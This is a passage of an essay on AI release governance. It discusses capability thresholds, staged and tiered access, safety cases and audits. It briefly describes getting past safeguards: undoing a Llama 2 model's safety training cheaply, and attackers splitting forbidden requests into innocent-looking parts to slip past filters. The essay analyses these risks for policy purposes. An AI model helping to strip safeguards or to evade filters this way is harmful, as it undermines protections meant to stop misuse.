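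The rule would also let a company progress at four times the baseline rate for a whole year without crossing the line. That company would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as the thresholds the rule is based on. Even the rate of 2.7, if it lasted a year, would exceed Anthropic's doubling. A rule that added up the extra progress and took effect once the total reached one year would cover both fast bursts and slower, longer accelerations.

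Since the rule uses public release dates, a company could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying the release of a finished model until the company's apparent rate of progress had fallen. An auditor who knew when training ended could prevent this. Like that of any rule based on past scores, its warning comes late, because a new model's help with research will show up only in its successors. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, it relied on what it expected from future models, which this rule wouldn't allow.

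### Several smaller decisions in place of one

Precise numerical thresholds avoid ambiguous and vague wording, but they make a lot depend on a single point in a score. A developer can make each decision less consequential by splitting the release into several smaller ones, such as widening access over time, giving different users different models, or restricting particular functions.

In a staged release, a company first gives the model to users it trusts, who are the people least likely to misuse it. If vetted security firms use the model for three months and no attacks result, the company has learned something about accidents and weak safeguards, but very little about what criminals would do with it.

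Tiered access is a more permanent arrangement. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers. Models for learning would be deliberately limited in ability and open to everyone, often with published weights. Among models for research and development, more capable ones would require more identification and monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, and developers wouldn't publish the weights because safeguards are cheap to remove. Researchers have undone the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

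Four criteria each place a model in a tier: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The model goes into the highest of those tiers, so a company can't get a powerful model into the lowest one by calling it educational. This avoids combining different abilities into one score, but it also produces more false alarms. If each criterion independently has a 10 per cent chance of placing a model too high, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent.

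Toh and Jain describe the top tier as models "at or near the frontier". Read literally, this means last year's most dangerous model would drop to a lower tier when stronger ones appeared, even though it could still do the same harm. They also advise setting the boundary mainly by tests of dangerous abilities, which is safer as long as the threshold stays fixed.

Tiers also create more lines, each with its own borderline cases. They are usually still worth using, because putting a model on the wrong side of one line leaves it with somewhat too many or too few restrictions, whereas the same mistake with a single line means wrongly releasing the model in full or not at all.

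Restricting single functions, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, keeps most of a model's benefits available. This works best when the dangerous function is easy to recognise, but attackers often make the same requests as honest programmers, such as asking the model to find the flaw in a piece of code. A strict filter therefore interrupts legitimate work, while a loose one lets attackers split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts.

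### Making the developer prove safety

Under most capability thresholds, a company can continue unless it finds that a model may be dangerous. A threshold could instead require the company to show that the model is safe, as Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers in version 3.2 of its policy for "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe.

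In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which developers of other dangerous technologies have long had to write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

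"Strong" and "compelling" are no less vague than "significant", so Anthropic's sentence contains two vague words where a capability threshold might contain one. The strength of an argument is also harder to measure than a model's effect on amateurs, which a trial can express as a success rate. The sorites paradox applies to arguments too, because the argument for the thirteenth model in a series will be nearly as strong as the argument for the twelfth.

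Reversing the burden of proof is most useful when tests are inconclusive. A company whose rule is "stop if the model significantly helps amateurs" can then carry on, while one whose rule is "release only with a strong argument that the model doesn't help them significantly" has to wait. The second rule therefore works like a safety buffer and, like a buffer, also makes the company hold back harmless models whose safety it can't demonstrate.

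A safety case also shows where people disagree. Suppose a company argues that amateurs gain little from a model, that its filters block most dangerous requests, and that nobody can steal the weights. Suppose also that each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If all three must be true for the model to be safe, the chance that it is safe is 73 per cent. If any one is enough, the chance is 99.9 per cent. A reader of a long report that lists all three as reassuring can't tell which argument the company is making. The truth will often be somewhere in between, and a critic can press the company on how the claims depend on each other.

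Safety cases can go wrong because their writers look for evidence that supports the conclusion and leave out dangers they haven't imagined. A company may also copy the last model's case and change a few figures. The company could make the standard firmer by writing down in advance which findings would defeat the case, such as a jailbreak that testers find within a hundred hours and that works on most forbidden requests. Someone would still have to decide whether a less clear finding defeats the case, and if the people who wrote the case make that decision, the reversed burden of proof won't stop them from releasing the model.

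### Who can stop a release?

In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, if its threshold for new weapons was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave significant help of the kind it described. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the company called this a very literal reading that missed the risks its policy was about, ruled that Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the threshold's purpose, but it was judging its own model against a threshold whose interpretation, purpose and wording it controlled.

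Reviewers inside a company, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can stop a release if the company's leaders let them. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether each stage's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear whether every borderline case reaches it.

Outside reviewers can test a company's evidence and find mistakes, but they can't stop a release, and they often depend on the company for access and permission to publish. Evaluators embedded in a company, such as those who have begun work at Anthropic, can see more. They could notice that staff were already using a dangerous model, that the company had quietly changed a test, or that a training run had started before the promised date. Their scrutiny could keep a company from misleading the public, but it could stop a release only if the company had agreed to wait for their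 approval or feared what they would say.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. At one release every five weeks, a company could bring out ten models before then. How much the audits can prevent will depend partly on the standard auditors use. If they check whether a company followed its own framework, they can expose a skipped test or a missing safeguard and make a repeat less likely. They will be much less useful when a threshold is vague, because a company that interprets "significant" in its own favor hasn't clearly broken its rules. An annual audit also comes too late for most of the releases it covers.

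The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. It could help a company that wants to be careful and fears that its competitors won't be, but because it is voluntary, it can't stop a company that decides to go ahead.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities, and that it would support state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026). A mandatory threshold could be as vague as a voluntary one, but a regulator or court could issue a ruling that binds the company and its competitors, and only this arrangement could stop a company determined to release a model.

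Newman and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the Berkeley recommendations on intolerable risk, want outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They point out that food and drug companies aren't the only judges of their products' safety. They also doubt that industry bodies are independent when the leading AI developers provide nearly all their funding. Toh and Jain consider self-assessment fast but unverified, and regulation by law authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer that independent institutes certify each model's tier.

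An independent judge would have biases too. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but few people will notice a useful model that it kept off the market. A regulator therefore has reason to accept too many false alarms, just as a company has reason to accept too many missed crossings. One safeguard would be to let the regulator delay a borderline model only for a fixed period. To extend the delay, it would have to publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind.
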